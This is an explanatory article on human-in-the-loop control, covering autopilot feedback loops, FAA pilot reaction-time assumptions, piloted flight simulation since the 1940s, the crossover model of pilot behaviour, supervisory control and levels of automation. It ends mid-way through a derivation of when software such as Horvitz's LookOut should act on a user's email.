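# Human-in-the-loop control of autonomous systems, from flight simulators to public oversight

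## What a human in the loop is and does

Human-in-the-loop (HITL) describes an automated process that needs a person's input to act or to learn. The person might steer an aircraft along a path calculated by a computer, confirm a fraud alert before a bank freezes an account, or label pictures to train an image classifier. Engineers in modelling and simulation used the phrase for a simulator with a live operator at the controls. Machine learning researchers separately adopted it for programs that improve using people's labels and corrections.

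Many people now also propose a human in the loop as a way to oversee AI. In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) considers this incomplete because one supervisor cannot settle what a whole society wants from a machine. He still starts with a person inside a control process, and the idea of a control process comes from feedback engineering.

### The feedback loop

Suppose a pilot levels off at 5,000 feet and presses the altitude button on the autopilot. The autopilot then repeats a short sequence. An instrument measures the aircraft's height from the air pressure. A computer subtracts that height from 5,000 feet and turns the difference into a command. A servo, a small electric motor, moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. The aircraft climbs or sinks a little, and the sequence starts again from the new height.

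Control engineers call the pressure instrument the sensor, the computer the controller, the servo the actuator, the aircraft the controlled process, and the difference between wanted and measured height the error signal. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from Karl Åström and Richard Murray's textbook on feedback, defines a system as closed-loop when its parts influence one another in a cycle and open-loop when something breaks the cycle. If the elevator were fixed at one angle, the system would be open-loop, and nothing would bring the aircraft back to the wanted height after a gust moved it.

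The heart of the controller fits on one line. Leaving aside sign conventions, a lecture in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Aircraft Longitudinal Autopilots* (2004) has it as

$$\delta = K\,(h_c - h)$$

where $h_c$ is the commanded height, $h$ the measured height, $\delta$ the elevator command, and $K$ a constant called the gain, which fixes how hard the autopilot pushes for each unit of error. A large gain sounds better than a small one, but an aircraft responds with a lag. A controller that pushes too hard is still pushing when the aircraft reaches its height, so the aircraft overshoots and the controller has to push back, and above a certain gain the swings grow instead of dying out. In the lecture's simplified model the gain has to stay near 0.01 in size. Rules of thumb then predict that the aircraft makes most of a height change in about 5 seconds, overshoots by some 30 percent and needs 28 seconds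 to settle. Even this works only because the design has a second, faster loop inside the first, which steadies the pitching motion.

The pilot is best thought of as a third loop around these two. Without an autopilot, the pilot also does the work of the inner loops. *How it works*, an explainer from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), compares the autopilot's sensor, processor and servo to the pilot's eyes, brain and muscles. With the autopilot on, the pilot supplies $h_c$ and watches. *Automated Flight Control*, a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handbook chapter, calls this a "managerial role". Engineers call it supervisory control when a person intermittently instructs and monitors a computer that closes the loop itself.

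### The control cycle and the training cycle

This autopilot does not learn, so its gain is the same at the end of the flight as at the start. Software that does learn has a second point at which a person can take part, and an ordinary email filter is an example with both.

When a message arrives, a spam filter scans it, scores its resemblance to known spam, and moves it to the spam folder if the score passes a threshold. This repeated sequence of sensing, deciding and acting is the control cycle. If the filter moves an invoice from a new supplier to the spam folder, the user can intervene in the control cycle by releasing it to the inbox. This intervention changes what happens to that one message.

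In many services, the same click also helps train the filter. The service keeps the invoice as an example of wanted mail and, at the next update, adjusts the filter to give similar messages lower spam scores. In this training cycle, the system produces output, receives feedback, and changes. Rahwan describes the opposite case, in which a user marks a message as spam and so becomes one of many humans in the loop of a learning system.

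The click affects one person at once in the release cycle, but in the correction cycle it takes effect later and, if the service's users share one filter, affects all of them. A wrong release gives one person an unwanted message, whereas spammers who open accounts and mark their own mail as wanted could bias a shared filter for everyone. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, count such deliberately bad advice among the common dangers of systems that take human guidance.

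The filter also depends on its user for its error signal, whereas the autopilot gets a running measure of its error from an altimeter. No instrument measures whether somebody wanted an invoice, so until the user clicks, the filter is in effect running open-loop.

### In, on and out of the loop

In the strict sense, a system has a human *in* the loop when it cannot act without that person's input. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, no person takes part while the system acts. (Debates about autonomous weapons use the same three terms.)

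Cockpits offer an unusually clear comparison of being in the loop and being on the loop. A flight director does the same sensing and computing as an autopilot but only displays the result, as bars on an instrument that the pilot follows by hand. An FAA airframe handbook (2022) describes it as essentially an autopilot without the servos. The aircraft follows the computed path only if the pilot moves the controls, so the pilot is in the loop. When the autopilot is on, it uses the same computation to fly the aircraft, and the pilot is on the loop.

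A pilot who follows a flight director by hand is in the loop, and the FAA warns in its chapter for pilots that this greatly increases the workload, since the pilot has to program the device as well as fly. The FAA also reports that pilots sometimes lose track of whether the autopilot is carrying out the cues or leaving them to the pilot. While a pilot is confused about being in the loop or on it, it's possible that nobody is steering.

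The email user holds two of these positions at once. In the control cycle, the user is on the loop, because the filter blocks mail without the user's approval but the service keeps the blocked mail where the user can find it. If the service deleted that mail, the user would be out of the loop. In the training cycle, the user is in the loop, at least if the filter learns only from its users' corrections.

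A stop button does not by itself put anyone on the loop. To stop a fault from doing harm, a person has to notice it, begin to act, and finish acting in time:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{react}} + t_{\text{recover}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

American aviation rules build in this inequality. Under the airworthiness rule for autopilots (in eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations), a malfunction may not create hazardous deviations in the flight path, assuming the pilot starts to correct it "within a reasonable period of time". *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), an FAA circular on how to show that an autopilot complies, gives the figures. Testers should normally allow at least one second for the pilot to notice a sudden failure. In climb, cruise, descent and holding, the test pilot then waits another three seconds before starting to recover. The wait is one second in manoeuvring flight and on approach,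 and the FAA allows testers to assume no wait at all in the last moments of a landing, below about 80 feet. A sudden fault in these tests therefore normally goes uncorrected for at least four seconds in cruise and at least two on approach.

These are test assumptions, not measurements of what pilots do on a dull night flight. An older FAA circular defended the three-second and one-second delays as reasonable because procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the autopilot at all times. By that reasoning, the delays are reasonable only if a pilot is actually monitoring.

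If a fault on approach becomes irrecoverable after a second and a half, the pilot is out of the loop for that fault, because a person cannot react in time. This is true even if the pilot is alert, with a thumb on the disconnect button and full authority to press it. To set a minimum height for using the autopilot on approach, FAA testers insert the worst failure that the safety assessment has identified, wait out the assumed delay, recover with a gentle manoeuvre, and measure the resulting deviation. With the same hardware, a pilot can therefore be in the loop at one altitude and out of it at a lower one.

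Slow faults also strain the inequality, because the pilot may have plenty of time but little to notice. For cruise, the FAA accepts that the altitude alert will reveal a vertical drift, but concedes that a sideways drift may go unrecognised for a significant period unless a bank-angle alert goes off. In such cases, keeping the pilot on the loop depends as much on the alarm as on the button.

The person also needs to be able to take over without working against the automation. The FAA tells pilots either to leave the autopilot alone or to disengage it, and never to "help" it by pushing on the controls. An autopilot holding altitude trims against the pilot's pressure. In some cases it has run the trim to its limit, and the FAA says more than a few such events ended in total loss of control and a crash.

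### What the person is there for

Rahwan gives the human two main functions. The first is to spot and correct misbehaviour. His example is a credit-scoring system that turns down an adult because somebody mistyped the applicant's age, an error that a clerk could catch from the photograph. The second is to be accountable. If somebody will bear the consequences of a harmful mistake, people can trust the system more, and the accountable person has a reason to keep mistakes rare. That person may work in a tight loop, like the operator of a drone, or in a very slow one, like the programmers who spend years developing a self-driving car. Rahwan finds it hard to think of an alternative to human accountability while nobody knows how to punish an algorithm.

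A third function is to supply information or values that the machine lacks. Rahwan discusses this as a way to make classifiers more accurate and robots quicker to learn. He leaves it off his list because his subject is regulation, but it belongs there. The email user who releases the invoice knows something the message doesn't contain. In a weightier case from Natarajan and colleagues, software warns a physician against prescribing oral steroids for a diabetic patient's injured knee. The physician may answer that the patient is in acute pain and that relieving it matters more. The pain is a fact the software may not have had. The judgement that relief outweighs the risk to a diabetic is a value, which no additional medical record would have supplied.

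A design can serve one of these functions and fail another. In a policy statement on autopilots, the FAA (2022) said it had traditionally certified them as conveniences that reduce workload but do not relieve the crew of any responsibility for the flight path. Under that principle, the crew remains responsible even during a fault that happens too fast for anyone to correct. The FAA did not rely on responsibility alone, since its evaluation criteria dealt mainly with how an autopilot failure affects the aircraft. A buyer of some other automated system who is told that "a human is always responsible" should still ask whether that human has the time, alarms and controls needed to intervene.

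A person can also perform some of these functions without the others. An email user corrects and informs the spam filter, yet nobody would blame that user when the filter loses an important message. A worker who labels training pictures informs a classifier but may never see it run. Programmers in Rahwan's slow loop can be held responsible for a self-driving car without being able to brake it.

### When the machine is the one assisting

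Natarajan and colleagues argue that many systems called human-in-the-loop should be called AI-in-the-loop, because a person makes the decisions. People can correct a video recommender's choices, but the recommender weighs their feedback and then picks the next video itself. The physician, by contrast, decides on the treatment and would be treating patients even if the software did not exist.

The distinction affects how a system should be evaluated. Developers usually judge a human-in-the-loop system by the model's accuracy (the share of its answers that are right), precision (the share of its alarms that are justified) and recall (the share of real cases it catches). For an AI-in-the-loop system, Natarajan and colleagues want evaluation to emphasize the person and the purpose of the whole process, such as patients' health. They consider ablation studies, in which researchers remove a component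 and see how the result changes, useful for human-in-the-loop systems and essential for AI-in-the-loop systems.

The two tests can give very different results. In an invented example, physicians working alone catch 80 of 100 dangerous prescriptions. A warning system flags 90 of the 100, a recall of 90 percent, but the physicians would have caught 78 of those anyway. That leaves 12 new catches, and if the physicians heed half of those warnings, the software prevents 6 dangerous prescriptions in 100. This assumes that they keep checking as carefully as before, so only a comparison of physicians with and without the software would show its actual effect.

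The sources of error differ too. When the machine decides, its designers have to worry about biased data and about how far to trust the people who advise it. When a person decides, biased data is still a problem, but the person may also misjudge the output. A physician may trust the software only when it agrees with what she already thought, and then a better model would change little. Natarajan and colleagues therefore put more weight on explanation and transparency in systems where a person decides, and they want designers to ask first whether a task that people already perform needs AI at all.

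Their classification of examples is less clear than the principle. They classify fraud detection, in which software flags suspicious transactions and humans confirm them, as automation. But if nothing happens until a human confirms, the human makes the final decision, so the case looks like AI-in-the-loop by the test of who decides. They do acknowledge that the two kinds are usually nested. For example, checking for drug interactions is defined well enough to automate, while the diagnosis around it is not. The drug checker can then be evaluated by both tests, using recall for the checker as a component and patients' health for the decision it informs.

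## Human operators in simulated control loops, since the 1940s

Aeronautical engineers had to test people and machines together long before there was software to advise physicians. An aircraft that calculations show is stable can still be hard for pilots to land, and discovering this in flight is expensive and sometimes fatal. In piloted simulation, a real pilot moves the controls while a computer calculates how the aircraft would respond.

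### A pilot inside the equations

Instructors used ground-based training devices from about 1910. According to *Manned Flight Simulation* (Dusterberry, 1985), these devices trained pilots to suit the aircraft, but designers later needed to make aircraft that suited pilots. For that they wanted a simulated aircraft whose behaviour they could change at will, which analogue computers made possible from about 1945.

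An analogue computer represents each quantity as a voltage. One of its basic circuits, the integrator, adds up its input over time, so it can turn a voltage representing vertical acceleration into one representing vertical speed. A second integrator turns the speed into height. If an engineer connects a control stick to the input and a meter to the output, a person can fly the simulated aircraft. In *Black Magic and Gremlins*, a history of the simulators he helped to program at NASA's flight research centre in California, Waltman (2000) recalls that digital computers were then too slow for this. The parts of an analogue computer all worked at once, so the simulated aircraft responded immediately, with an accuracy of about one part in 10,000.

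Aeronautical organisations other than the makers of training simulators bought their first analogue computers to solve large sets of differential equations, and Dusterberry doubts that any bought one to put a person in the loop. Engineers then wheeled the machines up to aircraft on the ground to troubleshoot automatic systems, and soon tried them on control systems that included a pilot.

Dusterberry divides the research simulators that followed into three classes. A rudimentary simulator was little more than a computer, a control device, a person and one instrument, such as a voltmeter or a horizon line on a cathode-ray tube. A dominant-cue simulator reproduced one sensation well, whichever mattered most for the task, such as the view of the target in a tracking task or the feeling of movement in others. Engineers were publishing results from dominant-cue simulators by the early 1960s. Multiple-cue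 simulators emerged from about 1964. They combined several sensations through television pictures of the outside world, moving platforms, sound and fuller instruments, and designers used them to study whole vehicles.

Simple simulators remained useful after more elaborate ones became available. Designers of the YC-14, a transport aircraft of the 1970s, used a multiple-cue simulator for critical tests that involved several systems at once, but found much simpler simulators adequate and cheaper for many phases of the work.

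Dusterberry notes that designers accepted simulator results for unprecedented vehicles, such as spacecraft, before they accepted them for ordinary aircraft. They trusted simulators for the new vehicles because they had no alternative, even though flight records for checking a simulator existed only for familiar ones.

Pilots also took some persuading. Waltman writes that the older ones were slowest to see the value of practising on the ground, while some of the newer ones insisted on having a simulator. He also repeats a story in which a programme manager balked at the price of a simulator and asked what people had done before they existed. "We named a lot of streets after pilots!" the project pilot answered, referring to those who had been killed.

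In 1955 a simulation at the same centre exposed an error that nobody was looking for. Two engineers, Richard Banner and Al Kuhl, were simulating violent rolling manoeuvres on a borrowed computer when an F-100 fighter crashed nearby, and they were asked to simulate that aircraft too. Their simulated F-100 swung from side to side with a different rhythm from the real one. Kuhl traced the mismatch to the method engineers had been using to calculate the aircraft's directional stability, its tendency to keep pointing where it is going, from flight records. He derived new equations, and the simulation then reproduced the flight conditions.

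### The man himself

In 1956, W. J. G. Pinsker presented the first report on piloted simulation for AGARD, NATO's advisory group on aerospace research. In his opening statement, which Dusterberry quotes, Pinsker argued that engineering is the science of predicting how machines will perform, so engineers have to study a machine and the person controlling it as one system. They could improve that system by adapting the machine to the person or the person to the machine, and they would automate tasks that exceeded human limits. Pinsker nevertheless expected pilots to keep flying for years, because a person could adapt, cope with emergencies and resist deception by jamming and decoys. He called man "the supreme servomechanism", a servomechanism being a device that corrects its own errors.

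Belsley (1963), in *Man-Machine System Simulation for Flight Vehicles*, ruled out replacing the pilot with a mathematical representation in design work. "We must use man himself as the controlling element", he wrote. Analysis could handle only a few of the things that pilots do, chiefly tracking a moving target. An experienced test pilot could also act as an extra experimenter, identifying problems and judging how serious they were. Belsley conceded that using experts in this way had serious practical and theoretical deficiencies, but thought the wider scope of the experiments more than made up for them.

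His best example is a study by Maurice White and Fred Drinkwater of the speed at which pilots approach an aircraft carrier. A slower approach makes stopping easier, but below a certain speed pilots become reluctant to continue. In flight research on many aircraft, pilots had attributed this reluctance to an inability to control altitude in about 70 percent of the configurations tested.

The simulator had only a stick, a throttle, an oscilloscope, an airspeed meter and a buzzer that warned of a stall. A horizontal line on the oscilloscope moved up and down with the aircraft's height, a tenth of an inch for each foot, and a shorter line showed vertical acceleration. The pilot held a constant height, rather than flying down an approach path, and tried lower and lower speeds until he settled on the slowest he found comfortable. Three test pilots from NACA, NASA's predecessor, did this for four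 aircraft configurations, and their average approach speeds agreed with the flight values to within 3 knots.

The agreement held because the simulator included the forces that determined the pilots' choice of speed, namely lift, drag, weight and thrust. If a pilot kept his speed up for another reason, such as a poor view from the cockpit or poor stability, the simulator gave too low a figure. It reproduced neither the view nor sideways motion, so engineers had to identify such aircraft from flight experience. Because the study covered three pilots and four configurations, it is better evidence that a crude simulator can work than that one usually will.

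Leaving something out of a simulation could also make the task harder than it was in real flight. Belsley describes a fixed-cockpit simulation of an aircraft that took off vertically by deflecting its propellers' slipstream downwards. Pilots found the change from hovering to forward flight very difficult or impossible. When engineers made the cockpit pitch and roll, the same pilots found a range of speeds and angles within which they could make the change, and later flights supported their conclusions. In other cases realistic motion made control harder, for example when very rapid rolling threw the pilot about.

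By 1963, moving simulators had completely failed to reveal one fault, pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's own corrections keep the aircraft swinging. Belsley thought that near the edge of stability, small details of motion and control-system behaviour dominated, and that simulators did not reproduce them well enough. Explaining why that edge exists requires a mathematical model of the pilot, which Belsley had ruled out.

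### An equation for the pilot

Modelling of human operators began during the Second World War, when the British electrical engineer Arnold Tustin studied how gunners steered a power-driven gun. He hoped to find a roughly linear relation between the error they saw and the movement they made. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, credit him with splitting the operator's behaviour into a linear part and a "remnant", the irregular behaviour that the linear part does not explain.

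Two British researchers had raised a well-known objection to this work before the war: a pilot changes his methods to suit each machine, so the laws he might follow are too numerous for a general analysis. McRuer and Krendel answered that this adaptability is what makes a simple law possible, because the combined behaviour of pilot and vehicle stays much the same even though the pilot's own behaviour varies enormously from one vehicle to another.

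In the basic experiment, a person watches a display that shows only the error, the gap between a mark and its target, and moves a stick to keep the gap at zero. The target moves unpredictably. The experimenters then change how the simulated vehicle responds to the stick.

| What the stick controls | What the person's stick movement resembles | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| The mark's speed | The error itself | 0.14 s |
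| The mark's acceleration | The error's rate of change | 0.43 s |
| An unstable mark that runs away if left alone | The error itself | 0.07 s |
| The mark's position | The error added up over time | 0.18 s |

The first three rows of this selection from McRuer and Krendel are results from a professional instructor pilot, and the last is from a relatively untrained non-pilot, so the delays are not strictly comparable across all four. In the first two rows, the same pilot's delay was about three times as long when he had to work from how fast the error was changing.

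Control engineers write multiplication by $s$ for taking a rate of change, division by $s$ for adding up over time, and $e^{-\tau s}$ for a delay of $\tau$ seconds. A vehicle whose speed follows the stick is then $K_c/s$, and the pilot who responds in proportion to the error is $K_p e^{-\tau s}$. Multiplied together they make $K_pK_c\,e^{-\tau s}/s$. If the stick controls acceleration, the vehicle becomes $K_c/s^2$, but the pilot now responds to the rate of change and becomes $K_p\,s\,e^{-\tau s}$. The extra $s$ cancels, and the product has the same form as before. This is the crossover model:

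$$Y_p(s)\,Y_c(s) \approx \frac{\omega_c\,e^{-\tau s}}{s}$$

where $Y_p$ is the pilot, $Y_c$ the vehicle, $\tau$ the effective delay, and $\omega_c$ the crossover frequency, which measures how fast a disturbance the pair can still correct. For disturbances slower than $\omega_c$, the loop's response is larger than the error and the vehicle follows its target closely. For faster ones the response is smaller than the error and feedback does little. The approximation is meant for the region around $\omega_c$, where stability is decided, and it leaves out the remnant.

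Jackson (1967), in *Measuring Human Performance with a Parameter Tracking Version of the Crossover Model*, independently tested the crossover model's form. He trained three people for ten days on a control that set a mark's speed, and another three on one that set its acceleration. He also built a circuit that continuously adjusted $\omega_c$ and $\tau$ to match the model's output to the person's. A separate frequency analysis of selected runs agreed well with the fitted curves near crossover in all but two cases, which Jackson attributed to an input signal that was too weak.

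### How much delay a loop can stand

When the error rises and falls in a regular wave, a correction that lags by half a cycle, or $\pi$ radians, adds to the error instead of subtracting from it. If the correction is also as large as the error, the oscillation sustains itself. The phase margin is how much more lag the loop can take before this happens.

To find it, put $s = j\omega$, the engineer's way of asking how the loop treats a wave of frequency $\omega$. The size of the response is $\omega_c/\omega$, which equals one exactly at $\omega = \omega_c$. The division by $s$ contributes a lag of a quarter cycle, $\pi/2$, and the delay contributes $\omega_c\tau$. What is left of the half cycle is

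$$\varphi_m = \pi - \frac{\pi}{2} - \omega_c\tau = \frac{\pi}{2} - \omega_c\tau$$

With a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the product is 0.9 radians, which leaves a phase margin of 0.67 radians, or about 38 degrees. Another 0.2 seconds of delay, perhaps from computer processing or a slow video link, raises the product to 1.5 radians and reduces the margin to about 4 degrees. The loop is then barely stable, and any disturbance will set off a long series of swings. The margin reaches zero at a total delay of 0.52 seconds.

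These are realistic values. Jackson's trained subjects on the acceleration-controlled mark averaged a crossover frequency of 3.37 and a delay of 0.356 seconds when the target moved fairly slowly, and 2.14 and 0.416 seconds when it moved faster. The formula puts their margins at about 21 and 39 degrees. At the same crossover frequency, the slower-target loop could have taken only another 0.11 seconds of delay. (Jackson's circuit approximated the delay, so these margins are rough.)

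Correcting harder makes the loop less steady, as raising the autopilot's gain does, because it raises $\omega_c$ and uses up the margin. With a delay of half a second, the person in the worked example can recover the original margin of 38 degrees by correcting more gently, at 1.8 radians per second. In McRuer and Krendel's approximation, the typical error for slow targets is inversely proportional to $\omega_c$, so the gentler correction increases it by about two thirds. A delay therefore forces the operator to trade accuracy against steadiness.

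This limit applies even to an operator who can react in time to a single emergency. The operator may respond to every error well within the time available and still drive the system into oscillation, because each correction is based on a situation that has already changed. The formula is the same whether the delay comes from nerves, software or a radio link, and people who steer remote manipulators over long distances face the same problem.

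The model describes only a practised operator who pays full attention to an unpredictable error. Drivers and pilots, however, routinely see what is ahead and act before an error appears. A clerk who approves one payment after another isn't in a continuous loop, so phase margin can't measure how well the clerk does.

### Real people and simulated ones

An engineer who has an equation for the pilot's behavior can simulate the whole system without a human pilot. The US military classifies simulations by whether the people and the equipment are real. In a *live* simulation, real people operate real equipment, as in a field exercise with mock weapons. In a *virtual* simulation, such as the piloted simulators described here, real people operate simulated equipment. In a *constructive* simulation, the people are simulated too. A computer run that uses the crossover model in place of the pilot is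 a small constructive simulation.

Many exercises mix the classes. In a typical air-traffic simulation, working controllers sit at radar displays and direct aircraft that exist only in the computer. Other people play the pilots, answering by voice and typing in the instructions they hear, while the computer may fly some of the background traffic. The controllers can try a new route or a warning tool on crowded traffic without risking a real collision. Aviation researchers also built aircraft that imitate other aircraft in flight, and Belsley recommended using these to check the results from ground simulators whenever possible.

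Constructive runs have two practical advantages. A computer can repeat a run exactly, given the same starting conditions and random numbers, and it can complete a run faster than real time. A simulation with a live pilot has to run in real time, but Waltman recalls running simulations up to a hundred times faster when there was no pilot or when a recording supplied the pilot's movements.

A pilot's behavior also varies from one run to the next, partly because of the remnant and partly because of learning. In Jackson's tests, crossover frequencies rose and delays fell with practice, by different amounts in different people. If a crew flies the old display in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, they may do better with the new one simply because they have warmed up. Experimenters therefore vary the order and compare averages, which is difficult with the handful of expert pilots that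 many studies can get. McRuer and Krendel add that a keen subject may unintentionally produce the results he thinks the experimenters want.

Even so, piloted simulation can train people for manoeuvres that would be dangerous to practise in the air, and reveal a design fault while the design is still cheap to change. It can also measure workload, which performance scores tend not to show. Pilots adapt to a bad vehicle, so the trace on the screen may look good even when the pilot is close to exhaustion. McRuer and Krendel treat this effort as something adaptation requires, and look for it in pilots' ratings and comments and in measures such as heart rate.

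Rare failures are much harder to study. A crew that spent eight hours a day in a simulator would wait an average of about 34 years to see a fault that occurs once in 100,000 flying hours. Experimenters can insert the fault to learn how pilots handle it once it occurs, but a crew that has come to a laboratory for the afternoon expects something to go wrong. Even if pilots recover correctly in all of 60 independent trials, the true rate of failed recoveries could be as high as 5 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Repeated trials with the same few pilots aren't independent, so the uncertainty is greater.

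Boredom is hard to simulate for a similar reason. Each of Jackson's trials lasted two minutes, and his subjects had an error to correct throughout. A pilot watching an autopilot over an ocean may have nothing to correct for hours, and attention tends to fade on long watches. To learn what that pilot will do when the autopilot fails, an experimenter has to make the simulation as long and dull as the flight, and can then test only one unexpected failure per session.

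## From operating machines to supervising them, since the 1960s

A bored pilot over the ocean is still inside the machine and can take the controls, but someone on Earth operating a mechanical arm on the Moon has to wait about 2.6 seconds for a radio signal to make the round trip. According to the crossover model, a person who corrects errors at an ordinary pace loses control when the delay reaches about half a second. Engineers got around this limit by giving up continuous steering, which changed the operator's job.

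### Move and wait

In *Remote Manipulation with Transmission Delay* (1965), William Ferrell, an engineer at MIT, had people operate a simple manipulator that moved in two directions and could grip, with the signals delayed by up to about three seconds. The operators came to move the hand as far as they dared, stop until they could see where it had gone, and then move again. Because they waited to see its current position before correcting errors, the arm did not oscillate.

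The operators paid for this in time. Leaving out their reactions, a task takes roughly

$$T \approx T_0 + N\tau$$

where $T_0$ is the time without a delay, $\tau$ the round-trip delay, and $N$ the number of times the operator has to stop and look. Ferrell found that $N$ depended on how exact the task was, not on the length of the delay. A task with 20 stops therefore takes an extra minute at a delay of 3 seconds. If the arm were on Mars and the round trip took 20 minutes, the same task would involve nearly seven hours of waiting.

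Nobody can make $\tau$ shorter than the signal's travel time, so Ferrell and his colleague Thomas Sheridan set out to reduce $N$. In 1967 they proposed putting a computer with its own sensors beside the remote arm. The operator could then send a single instruction, such as "close the gripper until it presses with a certain force, then lift." The computer would read the force and adjust the grip many times a second, without waiting for a signal from Earth. If two instructions replace 20 moves, a minute of waiting shrinks to six seconds. But the arm also does more between the operator's looks, so a bad instruction can do more damage before the operator sees it.

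Sheridan called this supervisory control, a term that also covers a pilot's work with an autopilot. In a 1992 book on telerobotics, he divided the operator's job into five tasks. The operator plans what the machine should do, teaches it by entering instructions or demonstrating a movement, monitors what happens, intervenes if it goes wrong, and learns from the result for next time. Only intervening is much like the old job of steering. Monitoring has caused the most trouble, although it looks the easiest.

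### The SUPERMAN experiments

Sheridan and Thurston Brooks, his student at MIT, built a supervisory system around a six-jointed arm. They named it Superman, after "supervisory manipulation", in a 1979 report of the same title. An operator could teach the computer a movement once and reuse it elsewhere. To remove a nut, for example, the operator placed the arm's hand on it and gave a signal. The computer gave the nut half a turn and pulled back gently to test whether it was off. If it wasn't, the computer turned the hand back and tried again.

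Brooks and Sheridan tested six tasks: fetching a tool from a rack, returning it, removing a nut, sorting 13 samples into two buckets by size, working a valve, and digging. They compared supervisory control with four manual methods. The crudest was a set of switches that moved each joint at a fixed speed. Next came a joystick with variable speed, then a master arm whose movements the remote arm copied, and finally a master arm that also let the operator feel the forces on the remote arm. Operators watched on television, with one view or two. The full design called for 1,120 runs, which the experimenters cut to 680 because the time the computer took on some tasks never varied.

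They split the time for each supervisory run into two parts, $T = t_i + t_p$, where $t_i$ is the time the person takes to bring the hand into position and start the routine, and $t_p$ is the time the computer takes to carry it out. Supervisory control helped most on the two tool tasks, because the operator started them by pressing a button and $t_i$ was almost zero. On the other tasks, the operator first had to move the hand by one of the manual methods, which took longer when the method was worse.

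Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, found supervisory control faster overall than every manual method except the master arm with force feedback. That arm was slightly faster, but supervisory control had a lower error rate than manual control in every case. Untrained operators gained more from supervisory control than trained ones. It also introduced a new kind of error, in which operators sorting samples occasionally pressed the wrong button and the computer delivered the sample to the wrong bucket.

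The 680 runs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because only seven people took part and only three of them did each of the first four tasks. The valve and digging results come from Brooks alone, who had over 200 hours of practice and knew the system intimately. The experimenters also imposed no delay, so they did not test the problem that had led Ferrell and Sheridan to supervisory control. They predicted that supervisory control's advantage would grow with a delay, and Ferrell's formula gives good reason to believe them. After the experiments, they noticed that operators had complained of fatigue and boredom in the manual runs and needed rests between them, but had done the supervisory runs back to back without anyone planning it.

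### Ten levels and four stages

The operator of the nut-removing arm hands over only some of the work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a 188-page review of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, lists ten ways to divide work between a person and a computer. The list became much better known than the rest of the review. The right-hand column below adds the person's position in the control cycle.

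| Level | What the computer does | The person is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only carries out a job that the person has fully worked out | In the loop |
| 2 | Helps by determining the options | In the loop |
| 3 | Helps determine the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | In the loop |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | In the loop |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | In the loop |
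| 6 | Selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it | On the loop |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports what it did | Out of the loop |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports only if it determines that the person should know | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | Out of the loop |

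At levels 7 to 10, a person is still on the loop if they can watch the job and interrupt it while it runs, but the list doesn't specify whether they can. The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most because a level 6 system goes ahead if the person has left the room, whereas a level 5 system does nothing.

A single number poorly describes a machine that does some parts of a job alone and leaves others to a person. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split the job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Designers can set a different level of automation for each stage. The three researchers advised designers to judge a choice first by its effect on the people involved, including their workload and awareness of the situation,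 and then by how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. By these criteria, a designer might automate sensing almost completely and still leave a risky decision to a person.

The collision-avoidance system on airliners, TCAS, shows the difference. It interrogates the radio transponders of nearby aircraft, computes how soon they will come closest, and instructs the pilot to climb or descend, which the pilot does by hand. On the single scale this is level 4. By stages, acquisition and analysis are almost fully automatic, the decision is at level 4, and the action is at level 1. On some newer Airbus models the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre while the pilot watches, ready to disconnect it. This changes only the action stage, but it moves the whole system from level 4 to roughly level 6 on the single scale.

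### What the levels leave out

At level 4, the pilot may ignore the instruction, yet airline procedures normally require pilots to obey it. The scale covers who selects an action and who performs it, but not who has authority over whom or what each party has to know about the others.

In *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools* (2018), Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich's main complaint was that levels of automation encourage designers to divide work between people and machines, when the two mostly have to coordinate it. A person who has handed a task to a robot still needs to see what the robot is doing, predict what it will do next, and be able to redirect it. Their alternative is a table that breaks the job into small pieces. For each piece, the designer records who could do it, who could help, and what information or control the helper would need.

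A mid-air collision in 2002 illustrates the problem. Two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, and 71 people died. The onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, had instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. The crew told to climb instead obeyed an air traffic controller who had told them to descend. Both aircraft had the same system at the same level of automation. The controller's screen did not show him either TCAS instruction, and no choice of automation level for the pilots would have changed that.

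Mica Endsley, a psychologist and engineer who has studied operators' awareness since the 1980s, defended the scale in the same year. She argued that a designer has to decide how much the machine will do, and that this decision has measurable effects on performance and awareness. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) is an early example of measuring these effects. Earlier work had mostly assigned each task either to the person or to the machine. This experiment varied the level between those extremes, which would be hard to do without some kind of scale, on the theory that intermediate levels keep the operator involved.

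So the scale is useful for comparing systems, but the critics have the stronger argument about using it to build one, because "level 5" does not specify any display, alarm or control.

### When the machine should ask

Designers usually fix the level of automation in advance. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, described a program called LookOut that set the level for each email. In mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the machine can take the next step. LookOut scanned an incoming email and estimated the probability that the reader wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask the reader, or open the calendar and fill in the appointment.

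The choice between acting and doing nothing comes down to a short calculation. Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants the action, $B$ the gain from acting when the user wants it, and $L$ the loss from acting when the user doesn't. Doing nothing counts as zero. The expected value of acting is

$$pB - (1-p)L$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{L}{L+B}$$

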